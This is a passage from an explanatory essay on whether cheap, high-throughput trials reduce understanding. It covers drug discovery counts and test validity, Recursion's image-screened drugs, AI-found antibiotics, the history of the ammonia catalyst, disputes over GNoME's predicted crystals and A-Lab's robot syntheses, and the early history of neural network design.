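Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Of the 78 target-based drugs in the Novartis count, 33 are biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins. Without biologics, target-based drugs lead by a much narrower margin, 45 to 33.

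The meaning of "phenotypic" also varies. The Novartis researchers applied it to only eight of those 33 others, the ones found by testing large numbers of compounds for an effect. The remaining 25 began with a substance whose effects scientists already partly knew. The same data therefore give a ratio of 45 to 33 or 45 to eight, depending on the definition.

The Novartis count covers all ten years of the earlier count and five more. The extra years matter too, but they probably can't explain the whole change. If both teams had classified drugs in the same way, there would have been 28 new target-based small molecules and at most five others from 2009 to 2013. That would be a sudden reversal, so the two teams probably classified some of the same drugs differently.

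Sadri's figure is low partly because it covers the whole history of modern medicine, including the many decades when nobody could purify a target. It also depends on the kind of test that found each drug. A team may have had a protein in mind but picked its compound by watching animals, and a count based on assays would not count that drug as target-based. According to Derek Lowe's summary, quoted in *Types is Types* (2023), the target-based share of Sadri's approvals has grown over the years but has not exceeded the phenotypic share in any year.

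None of these counts is a good test of the effects of cheap chemistry. In the Novartis data, a target-based drug typically took 20 years from the first published idea to approval, and other drugs took 25. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985. At the 20-year pace, a project that began with a combinatorial library in 1995 would have reached approval in 2015, after the first two counts had ended.

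### A target is only part of an explanation

Cheap screening in chemistry usually needs a purified target. A company can mix a billion compounds with a protein in one test tube, but it can't give them to a billion mice. Cheap screening therefore favoured projects that began with a named mechanism, while animal testing, which was slower and more expensive, produced many of the drugs that nobody could explain. In this industry, cheaper experiments may have led to successful drugs that were better understood, which the simple version of the claim would not predict.

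The connection doesn't always hold. Furka describes an experiment in which researchers injected a library of 194 million compounds into frog eggs and found some that bound to a protein inside living cells. AI systems that analyze images of cells have since made it easier to screen compounds for their effects without first choosing a target.

Companies also have reasons to name a mechanism that are unrelated to the cost of testing. *Measuring Drug Target Success* warns that anyone who tries to advance a drug without a proposed mechanism will "lose all credibility", though drugs often turn out to work differently than their makers thought. Companies may therefore name some targets to get projects funded, whether or not the drugs work that way.

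Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, give examples of how identifying a drug's target can leave much about how it works unexplained. Daclatasvir, a treatment for hepatitis C, came from a screen for compounds that stopped the virus from copying itself. Researchers then found that it acts on a viral protein called NS5A, but this did not explain why tiny doses work, or how the drug can be effective with less than one molecule for every 1,000 copies of the protein.

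Chemists designed imatinib, a leukaemia drug, to block one abnormal protein. It also blocks several others, which probably contributes to its effect on other cancers. By the what-if test, the designers could predict the drug's effect on the intended protein, but not all of its effects in a patient.

Chemists developed lenalidomide, a successful blood-cancer drug, from thalidomide because of what thalidomide did in patients and laboratory tests. They learned how lenalidomide works several years after it was approved. It attaches to part of the cell's waste-disposal system and makes that system destroy proteins it would normally leave alone. Other researchers are now using this idea to design new drugs.

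### A better test or a faster one

The inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why drug candidates had become more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s, even though chemists were making far more compounds and testing them far more cheaply.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a score on an early test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two, ρ, measures the test's validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, the test is useless. They found that a change of 0.1 in ρ can matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates screened.

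A simplified model shows why. Suppose scores and true values both follow a bell curve. The top-scoring of N candidates will score z standard deviations above the average, and its true value will on average be ρ × z. But z grows very slowly with N. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. The table gives the winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above an average candidate.

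| Validity (ρ) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

Improving the test from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. Improving it from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as screening nearly a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley conclude that speeding up a poor test does little good and that a company should improve it first.

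They also warn against checking one laboratory test against another. If a second test agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients, adding it can make the final selection worse. The agreement might also give a team unwarranted confidence.

Choosing the wrong test is a separate danger from not understanding the design. A chemist may know exactly how a compound binds its target and still have a useless drug, because blocking that target doesn't help patients. Cheap trials make it easier to find the compound that binds best, but they don't show whether binding was the right thing to measure. Someone has to understand the disease well enough to choose a good test, or have evidence from patients that the test works.

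Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's tests have become less valid over time. A test that predicts results in patients well soon leads to good treatments, and companies then have less reason to work on that disease. The diseases that remain are those with poor tests. They also suspect that scientists have been too enthusiastic about tests on isolated molecules, which are fast partly because they leave out the rest of the body. If moving from animals to purified proteins lowered ρ from 0.4 to 0.3, the drop would cancel almost all the benefit of screening a hundred times as many compounds.

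Nobody knows whether it did. To measure the correlation properly, a company would have to give patients a sample of the compounds that failed its test as well as those that passed.

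## Drugs found by AI from cell images and growth tests

Screening compounds for a useful effect without first choosing a target used to be slow because people had to watch sick animals or look at cells through a microscope. Robots and neural networks now do most of the observing. A company can test thousands of compounds on living human cells without knowing what a successful one will do inside them.

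### From a picture to a score

The American company Recursion built its business on this method. A typical screen has five steps:

1. Biologists switch off a gene in human cells so that the cells resemble those of people with an inherited disease.
2. Robots spread the cells over plates with hundreds of small wells and add a compound to each well.
3. They stain the cells with fluorescent dyes, and a microscope photographs them.
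4. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers describing how the cells look.
5. Software compares the lists, and researchers keep the compounds that make diseased cells look healthy.

For the last step, let h and d be the average lists for healthy and diseased cells, and x the list for diseased cells after treatment. A simple score for how far the compound moves the cells back towards health is

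r = (x − d)·(h − d) / |h − d|²

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products. A score of 0 means no progress and 1 means all the way. Any change left over after subtracting r(h − d) from x − d is in some other direction and may be a side effect.

Suppose only two numbers describe the cells, with healthy cells at (10, 2) and diseased cells at (4, 10). Compound A moves the diseased cells to (9, 4), so r is 0.78 and the leftover change is 0.4 units long. Compound B moves them to (12, 10), so r is 0.48 and the leftover change is 6.4 units long, which means B mostly changes the cells in other ways. The researchers would keep A, though they couldn't learn from these numbers why it works.

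Real lists are much longer. Recursion's *Positive Phase 1b/2 Results from Ongoing REC-4881 TUPELO Trial* (2025) mentions over a thousand features. Long lists help researchers explain a compound later, because compounds that act on the same protein often change cells in similar ways. Researchers can compare an unexplained compound's list with those of drugs they already understand, which gives them a weak clue to how it works.

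Recursion says it can run up to millions of laboratory experiments a week. It reported spending $89.6 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 (Recursion, 2026). At one million experiments a week, that total, which also covers trials in patients, would come to about $7 an experiment.

### REC-994 and the brain

Recursion's first project was cerebral cavernous malformation (CCM), a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed. The only approved treatment is surgery. Chris Gibson, later the company's chief executive, and his colleagues described their screen of 2,100 known drugs and other active compounds in *Strategy for identifying repurposed drugs for the treatment of cerebral cavernous malformation* (2015).

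Researchers silenced a gene called CCM2 in cells from the lining of human blood vessels. Without it, the junctions between cells break and stiff fibres form inside the cells. The researchers first tested for compounds that reversed both changes, according to the review *Bringing CCM into a dish*. In three slower tests, they then measured how well a layer of cells resisted an electric current, which shows whether it leaks, measured how much the skin vessels of mice without the gene leaked, and finally scanned the mice by MRI. This left two promising compounds, vitamin D3 and tempol. Recursion developed tempol as REC-994.

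Chemists already knew that tempol removes superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. So when the patient trial began, Recursion knew what the drug did chemically and had a plausible reason why it might help. But superoxide affects many processes in a cell, and Recursion had picked tempol because of its results in the screen.

The trial compared two doses with a placebo in 62 patients. Philpott (2025), in *Recursion axes drug programmes to streamline pipeline*, reported that the drug met its main goal, which was safety. After a year, MRI scans showed signs that lesions were shrinking at the higher dose, but patients did not feel or function better. Everyone then moved to the higher dose or stayed on it, and the signs disappeared. In its message to patients, in the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Statement from Recursion regarding REC-994 Trial*, the company gave most weight to the finding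 that people who switched from placebo did not improve either. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Gibson's team was fairly careful, since it didn't rely on cell images alone and ran its later tests in live animals. But all four tests used cells or mice that lacked the same gene. The hereditary form of the disease can come from a fault in any of three genes, and many patients don't have the hereditary form. The results could therefore agree and still not hold for patients, which is the danger that Scannell and Bosley describe.

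A company also learns less from a failure like this when the drug's mechanism is uncertain. If it knows which process the drug should change and can measure that process in patients, a failed trial shows either that the drug didn't change the process or that changing it doesn't help. Without that measurement, the company learns only that the drug didn't work.

### REC-4881 and bowel polyps

Recursion had more success with familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited disease in which a faulty gene called APC causes hundreds or thousands of polyps to grow in the gut. Without treatment, nearly all patients get bowel cancer, typically before 40, so surgeons often remove the colon when patients are in their early twenties. Recursion screened for compounds that made human cells without APC look normal, and REC-4881 was among the best.

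The drug company Takeda had already tested this compound against solid tumours. The compound blocks MEK1 and MEK2, two proteins in a chain of signals that tells cells to grow, so the screen found a new use for a drug whose mechanism was already known. In further laboratory tests, Recursion found that the drug reduced the overactive signalling in cells without APC, but saw no such effect in models of hundreds of other cancer-related genes. Recursion licensed the drug and took it into an FAP trial only after these tests.

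The company understood REC-4881 much better than REC-994, judged by the what-if test. Doctors knew from other MEK blockers to expect side effects such as an acne-like rash, and the rash did appear. Three of the 19 patients had side effects classed as severe, and none had worse ones.

In December 2025, Recursion announced that 12 weeks of treatment had cut polyp burden, the sum of the polyps' diameters, by a median of 43% in 12 patients. Nine of the 12 improved. Twelve weeks after stopping the drug, nine of the 11 patients still being assessed had fewer or smaller polyps than at the start.

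The trial had no placebo group, so the company compared these patients with 55 similar people in a Dutch registry who had received no treatment. Polyp burden rose in 87% of the untreated people and fell in 3%. This comparison makes the count of nine out of 12 look stronger than it is, because the registry's median growth of 28% a year is about 6% in 12 weeks, which a doctor measuring polyps through an endoscope could easily miss or mistakenly record as a small fall. Measurement error is a much less likely explanation for a 43% drop. But the doctors knew that everyone was on the drug, and the results excluded patients who had taken less than three quarters of their doses. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade magazine, reports that a rival drug, eRapa, has a full year of data from a larger group, and that differences between the trials rule out a direct comparison.

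The next trial, which Recursion plans to start in the second half of 2027, should settle more. Griffith (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, that the company and the FDA had agreed on the trial's design, including a new measure of success based on adenomas, the type of polyp that can become cancer.

### Antibiotics from a model that gave no reasons

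In a growth test, researchers add a compound to bacteria and measure how much the bacteria grow. The test gives only one number per compound, so it reveals less than a cell image about how the compound works.

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on growth tests of 2,335 compounds. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates by how likely each was to stop *E. coli* from growing. The team tested the top 99, and 51 worked. One of these, a former diabetes candidate that they named halicin, killed many drug-resistant bacteria and had a structure very different from those of known antibiotics. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a 2026 review, the wider search covered more than 100 million molecules.

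The network gave each molecule a score but no explanation. The researchers looked for the mechanism themselves, and the paper that announced halicin also reported evidence that it disrupts the flow of protons across the bacterial membrane, a flow that bacteria use for energy.

Felix Wong, Collins and colleagues then tried to explain a model's predictions in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They tested about 39,000 compounds for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and for harm to human cells, trained networks on the results, and used the networks to score 12 million more. For promising molecules, a search program removed atoms and bonds to find a small fragment that still scored high by itself. This is ablation on a model, where each test costs almost nothing. The team grouped molecules that shared a fragment into candidate classes, and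 bought and tested 283 compounds. They found a new class that kills drug-resistant staphylococci, and one member also worked in infected mice.

A chemist can use the fragments to decide which part of a molecule to keep when making variants, which helps answer what-if questions about structure. But the fragments explain the network's prediction, not what the molecule does inside a bacterium. Wong and colleagues still needed laboratory experiments to investigate that, and these again pointed to the membrane.

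### A cheaper explanation

AI helped explain how enterololin, an antibiotic announced in 2025, works. The compound suppresses a group of gut bacteria linked to flare-ups of Crohn's disease but leaves most others alone, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*. MIT News' *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* also credits AI with finding the compound by sifting more than 10,000 molecules. The 2026 review *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* instead describes a more ordinary search, in which Stokes's group, by then at McMaster University in Canada, tested about 11,000 molecules for their effect on growth and narrowed the field by weight, structure and chemical properties.

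Scientists already knew that enterololin blocks Bub1, an enzyme that helps human cells divide. Bacteria don't have this enzyme, so blocking it couldn't explain the drug's effect on them, whereas REC-4881's known mechanism helped explain its new use.

The group used DiffDock, an MIT program that predicts how a small molecule fits against a protein. It predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria use to move fatty proteins to their outer membrane. Three later tests supported this prediction. The researchers bred bacteria resistant to the drug and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and reduced the supply of LolCDE in the bacteria.

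Stokes says in McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* that a thorough study of a mechanism can take two years and cost about $2 million, and that this one took six months and $60,000. It cost about 3% as much, which supports the earlier argument that cheap trials and cheap computing also make explanations cheaper. But the comparison is with his own estimate of a typical study, and DiffDock probably doesn't account for the whole saving. The group had already worked on abaucin, another antibiotic that interferes with the same transport system. It wrote in its paper, as quoted by ContagionLive (2025), that it used the program to explore "this mechanistic hypothesis", so the researchers seem to have suspected the mechanism before they ran the program, and a compound with an entirely new target would have been a harder test.

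### What regulators require

American law requires a company to show that a drug is safe and to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works, but not to explain how it works. A company that doesn't know a drug's mechanism has to say so on the label, as modafinil's maker does. An application to begin testing in people must describe the mechanism if the company knows it. European product information also gives the mechanism only if it is known.

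Companies usually look for a mechanism anyway, because it helps them choose a dose, improve the molecule and watch for particular kinds of harm. McMaster University says it also helps regulators judge whether a drug is suitable for people. Stokes told MIT News that working out how molecules kill bacteria is harder than finding ones that do so in a dish, and that nobody can turn them into safe treatments without knowing how they work.

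The cost of human trials gives companies another reason to study how a drug works. Suppose a large trial costs $50 million, and a study of the drug's mechanism might reveal beforehand that the trial would fail. A $2 million study pays for itself if it has a 4% chance of preventing a wasted trial. A $60,000 study needs a chance of only about one in 800. Cheap screening has removed the need for a theory at the start of a project, but later trials are still expensive enough that a theory is worth paying for before they begin.

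These cases are a favourable sample, because scientists already knew all the compounds, except those in Wong's new class, from some other use. Takeda had in effect already paid to find out how REC-4881 works. A new molecule from an image screen would have no such history, and a small company short of money might test it in patients while knowing less about how it works.

### AI drugs in late 2026

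*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI-discovered drugs had reached trials in patients by July 2026. Those that had were more likely than other drugs to pass the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but this advantage may not last into later phases. REC-994 passed the first phase but disappointed in later testing. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

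Many AI projects start from a target, so their makers have a proposed mechanism from the start. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of its lung-fibrosis drug, rentosertib, and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, people on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average while those on placebo lost some, but each group had only about 18 people.

Recursion now works this way too. Its cancer drug REC-7735 targets one mutant form of a well-known protein, and the company needed only 242 compounds and ten months to get from a first hit to a candidate for patients. It has also used its imaging method to study genes instead of drugs. For the drug company Genentech, it switched off genes across the genome in human nerve cells and recorded how the cells changed. The partners then put the most promising genes through three rounds of laboratory checks. In August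 2026 Recursion announced that Genentech had chosen one as a target, though chemists have yet to design a drug for it.

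## Materials: the ammonia catalyst and the robot laboratories

Chemists at the German company BASF tested thousands of mixtures to find the catalyst used to make most of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. Factories used it for about sixty years before anyone could explain in detail how it worked. Robots can now make inorganic powders with very little human labour, but in the best-known case chemists have argued for years about what the robots made.

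### Iron with traces of other oxides

Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃), but very slowly, because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are so strongly bonded. The chemist Fritz Haber decided that an industrial process would need high pressure and a much better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. According to the Catalysis Society of Japan (2023), he found manganese more active than iron and cerium more active still, then turned to the heavier metals in groups 8 to 10 of the periodic table. One of these, osmium, worked very well in 1909, but it is among the rarest metals on Earth.

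That year BASF assigned Carl Bosch to develop a factory process, and Bosch's assistant Alwin Mittasch looked for a cheaper catalyst. His team built small high-pressure reactors that held a few grams of material in a removable cartridge, and ran many of them side by side. They carried out roughly 10,000 tests on thousands of mixtures. Pure iron worked badly, but a sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well. Mittasch guessed that impurities in the ore were helping, so the team added other substances to pure iron, alone and in combination. By 1910 they had a good catalyst made of iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium oxide. The first plant opened in 1913, and the industry still uses nearly the same recipe.

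By the what-if test, Mittasch's team understood the recipe well but the reaction poorly. They knew which additives helped and that traces of sulphur would ruin the catalyst, but not how iron split nitrogen molecules or what the potassium did. It is hard to blame cheap trials for this, because nobody in 1910 had instruments that could study a single layer of atoms on a metal surface, and a chemist who insisted on having the theory first would have waited decades.

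Some trials in the same project were very expensive. The first steel reactors burst, according to BASF (2013), and Bosch studied the damaged metal rather than trying thousands of steels. He found that hot, compressed hydrogen was attacking the steel, so he lined the reactors with soft iron and drilled small holes in the outer steel to let the hydrogen out. BASF did without an explanation when a failed trial used up only a few grams of powder, but looked for one when it destroyed a reactor. That fits the earlier toy calculation, though the explanation for the steel was also much easier to find.

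Gerhard Ertl, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2007, began studying the reaction on single crystals of iron in the 1970s. He established that a nitrogen molecule sticks to the iron and splits, and that each nitrogen atom then picks up three hydrogen atoms, one at a time. BASF's *Ammonia synthesis* gives the energy at each of these stages. Splitting the nitrogen is the slowest step, though it goes much faster on some faces of an iron crystal than on others. Potassium speeds it up by helping the surface hold nitrogen molecules, while the aluminium oxide mainly stops the iron grains from merging. Researchers are still working out the details. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that the additives form cement-like material that supports the catalyst's pores, and that a finely spread form of potassium determines the rate of the reaction.

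Factories could safely rely on an unexplained catalyst because Mittasch's small reactors measured how much ammonia it produced at a given temperature and pressure, which is almost exactly what matters in a factory. Operators also notice when the catalyst wears out, because the yield falls.

### Predicting crystals by the million

Materials scientists can now do much of their search for new materials by computer. They usually start by checking whether a crystal is stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of other substances, containing the same elements in the same proportions, has lower energy.

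Take a made-up compound, A₃B. Suppose the pure elements have an energy of 0, and the known compound AB has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The atoms of A₃B could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of −0.50 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.52 eV per atom, it is stable by 0.02 eV, or 20 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. At −0.48 eV per atom, it should break down into AB and A.

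Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searched for stable crystals in repeated rounds:

1. A program took known crystals and replaced some or all of the atoms of one element with another. This gave more than a billion candidates over the whole project.
2. A graph neural network, which represents atoms as points and passes information between neighbours, estimated each candidate's energy. It was a surrogate model, like the networks that predict how metal shapes on a radio chip will behave.
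3. For the candidates that looked stable, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory (DFT) gave a better estimate.
4. The researchers added the results to the network's training data and started again.

In the first round, fewer than 6% of the structures the network selected passed the DFT check. After six rounds, more than 80% did, so finding each stable crystal took about 1.25 DFT calculations instead of at least 17. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those already on record. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable.

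The 80% figure measures agreement with DFT, which is an approximation. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of standard DFT energies at tens of meV per atom, about the same size as most compounds' margin of stability, so the 20 meV margin in the example could easily be an error. Merchant and his co-authors found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other scientists had made independently. Some of the predictions were therefore right, but 736 is only 0.2% of 381,000, and nobody had tried to make most of the others.

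### Crystals with too much order

Two experienced chemists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked whether the predicted compounds were new, credible and useful, and were not impressed (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*). They picked ten of the 384,870 listed structures at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. Nearly 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, technetium or plutonium, which rules out most ordinary uses. GNoME's developers had not shown that any of the listed compounds did anything useful.

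Their most serious objection was that GNoME assigned similar atoms to separate positions in a crystal. In the predicted compound TbSmSeO₂, for example, it gave terbium and samarium their own positions, although the two metals are chemically almost alike. In a real sample they would almost certainly be distributed at random over the same positions, and chemists already know crystals with that disordered structure.

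The mistake arises because the DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, and chemists make crystals in furnaces. Heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy per atom by about

f × kT × ln 2

where f is the fraction of atoms on the shared positions, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C, kT is about 110 meV. Two fifths of the atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are terbium or samarium, so the gain from disorder is about 30 meV per atom. The ordered version would need a larger energy advantage than that to form at this temperature.

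Cheetham and Seshadri also found signs of false order across the whole list. Giving similar atoms separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in the GNoME list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they make up about a third of the entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it makes up 1%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the sample of ten, and it needed no laboratory work.

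Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that other scientists had already made hundreds of the materials, and that it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. That is a fair answer on novelty, since a familiar structure with new elements can have valuable properties, but it doesn't address the objection about disorder. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the approach was sound and the overall compositions were believable.

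### What the robots made

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, took the next step, making predicted compounds. Software generated recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took an X-ray pattern of each product. A program analyzed the pattern and changed the recipe if the target had not formed. According to Chemistry World (2024), the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Human help brought the total to 43.

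At that rate A-Lab ran about 360 experiments, far fewer than Mittasch's team. But Mittasch's chemists only had to measure how much ammonia came out, while A-Lab had to identify the crystals in a powder, which is much harder.

X-rays reflect strongly from layers of atoms at certain angles. If the layers are a distance d apart and the X-rays have wavelength λ, the first reflection comes at the angle θ where

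λ = 2d sin θ

Each crystal therefore produces its own set of peaks. To identify a powder, an analyst proposes a crystal structure, calculates the peaks it would produce, and adjusts the structure until they match the measured ones. This is called Rietveld refinement, and A-Lab automated it.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, repeated the analysis and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. One of their examples is Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, and the pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). With copper X-rays, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms, this gives a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If the two metals are mixed at random, identical layers also lie halfway between the repeats, and their reflections cancel the peak. A-Lab's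 sample lacked this peak, which indicates that its metals were mixed and that it was not the predicted crystal.

The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to an ordinary mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203, or 26% of the way from the first to the second, which is about what a mixture would give, because a quarter of the metal in Mg₃NiO₄ is nickel. The robots had probably made a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

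Leeman and colleagues counted four problems among the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes. The other seven of the 43 products were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Calculated peaks fitted the data very badly | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
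| Compound already reported | 3 |

Many products had more than one problem. Five of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In some of these, X-rays can hardly distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because tin, indium and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons. The laboratory would have needed another kind of measurement for those compounds, because better software for reading the X-ray patterns would not have helped.

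### The correction

Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defence would justify publishing imperfect automatic results, but not calling the compounds new without having people check them.

In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The article's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

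Much of the remaining gap between 36 successes and the critics' verdict of none comes from how each side defines success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, explain that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Leeman and colleagues don't accept this, because order can change a crystal's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Their stricter standard makes more sense for a laboratory that claims to have made a particular predicted crystal, though A-Lab's may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a robot can combine the right elements into roughly the right structure.

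The problems were in the choice of targets and the automated interpretation of results, not the number of trials. Many of the targets were ordered crystals that were unlikely to form. The energy calculations ignored disorder and the automatic X-ray analysis often missed it, so the analysis couldn't reliably reveal errors in the calculations. Scannell and Bosley's warning about drug tests that agree with each other applies here too.

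These powders were also not opaque in the way that Thompson's evolved circuit was. A solid-state chemist can easily explain a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. A-Lab's team had misidentified its products, and understanding how a crystal works does not help if the sample is a different crystal.

Having people check everything would greatly slow a robot laboratory. If a careful analysis takes a chemist half a day, 21 samples a day would occupy more than ten chemists. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robot laboratory that has to wait for human analysis may be no faster than a traditional one.

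### Better guesses before the furnace

Di Gianluca's group at the University of Florida tested predictions more strictly. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, and melted each compound's ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and inexpensive. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds passed, ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and many of the rest separated into several substances.

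A simple filter for disorder would have helped. Another group's model uses only a compound's formula to estimate the chance that it is disordered. None of the targets it rated above 50% formed the predicted crystal, while the three successes had ratings of about 20%. But several compounds with ratings near zero also failed.

Other teams' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single chemical family, and another that attempted 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. They suggest that the first group may have done so well because chemists already had good intuitions about that family. The second group chose combinations of elements with no known three-element compounds, and for some of these combinations such compounds may not exist.

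Chemical knowledge still improves the choice of trials, even when a computer can propose candidates with little effort. It may also save a team from rediscovering old compounds. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures with a requested property, proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a very stiff material. Chemists made a disordered form and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, reasonably close to the target of 200. But as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out, other chemists had already made the disordered form in 1971.

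### Recipes with reasons

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment from the results so far, have done better where the product's performance is easy to measure. In 2025 a team at MIT led by Ju Li described CRESt, a system that combines robots with AI models that analyze papers and images. In three months it explored more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests to find a fuel-cell catalyst. The best one contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Like Mittasch's tests, these measured almost directly what a user would want. The researchers suggested, as a partial explanation, that the cheaper elements create better surroundings for the reaction and help the catalyst resist poisoning. Explaining what each of the eight elements does would take much more work.

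A widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that an AI tool had made materials scientists at a large company much more productive. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, so the paper isn't evidence either way.

Language-model agents can explain why they chose a material before anyone makes it. In November 2026 Pires and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent access to their database of 193,416 stable compounds, models that predict properties, and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked it for a non-toxic solar-cell material, made from common elements, that nobody had tried in a cell. The agent worked alone for 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

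The agent's first choice, SrSnS₂, had suitable properties, but the best reaction for making it would release only 6 meV per atom. The agent rejected it because the strontium and tin would probably mix at random in the furnace. The formula for mixing entropy supports this. Half of the atoms would be on shared positions, so mixing would lower the free energy by about 38 meV per atom at 1,000°C. A-Lab's targets needed this check for disorder.

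The agent then proposed Sr₂ZnP₂ and estimated its band gap, which determines what light it can absorb, at 1.63 eV. The researchers calculated 1.50 eV, so the estimate was within the expected error. The agent's reasons cover both how to make the compound and why it might work, and a chemist can check each one. But Pires and colleagues ran each question only once, so these examples don't show how often the reasons are right. They also note that materials science has nothing like a proof checker, since confirming a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

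The table of reactions alone would not have produced good recipes. When Pires and colleagues ranked possible recipes by the energy each releases, the ranking did worse than chance at picking out the ingredients chemists had used. The top-ranked reactions tended to involve materials that nobody handles in air. The agent needs the literature for this kind of practical knowledge, which chemists acquired by making things themselves.

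## Automated search for neural network designs

Researchers can test a neural network design entirely on a computer. They describe the network in code, train it and measure its accuracy, so a trial costs little more than the computing time.

A neural network's architecture and its weights can each be hard to understand. The architecture is the set of operations the network performs, their order, and how they connect. A person or a search program chooses it. The weights are the numbers those operations use, often millions or billions of them. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by making small adjustments that reduce the network's errors.

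### Features that nobody wrote

Until 2012, the best image-recognition programs relied on features that people had designed. One of these, the histogram of oriented gradients, divides a picture into small squares and measures how strongly the edges in each square run in each direction. An engineer could say what every number meant, but a second program learned which combinations indicated a cat, so even these systems were only partly transparent.

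In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The winner in 2011 missed 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that missed 15.3%. The next best team, which used hand-designed features, missed 26.2%. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned its own features in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning network in 2015 missed 3.6%.

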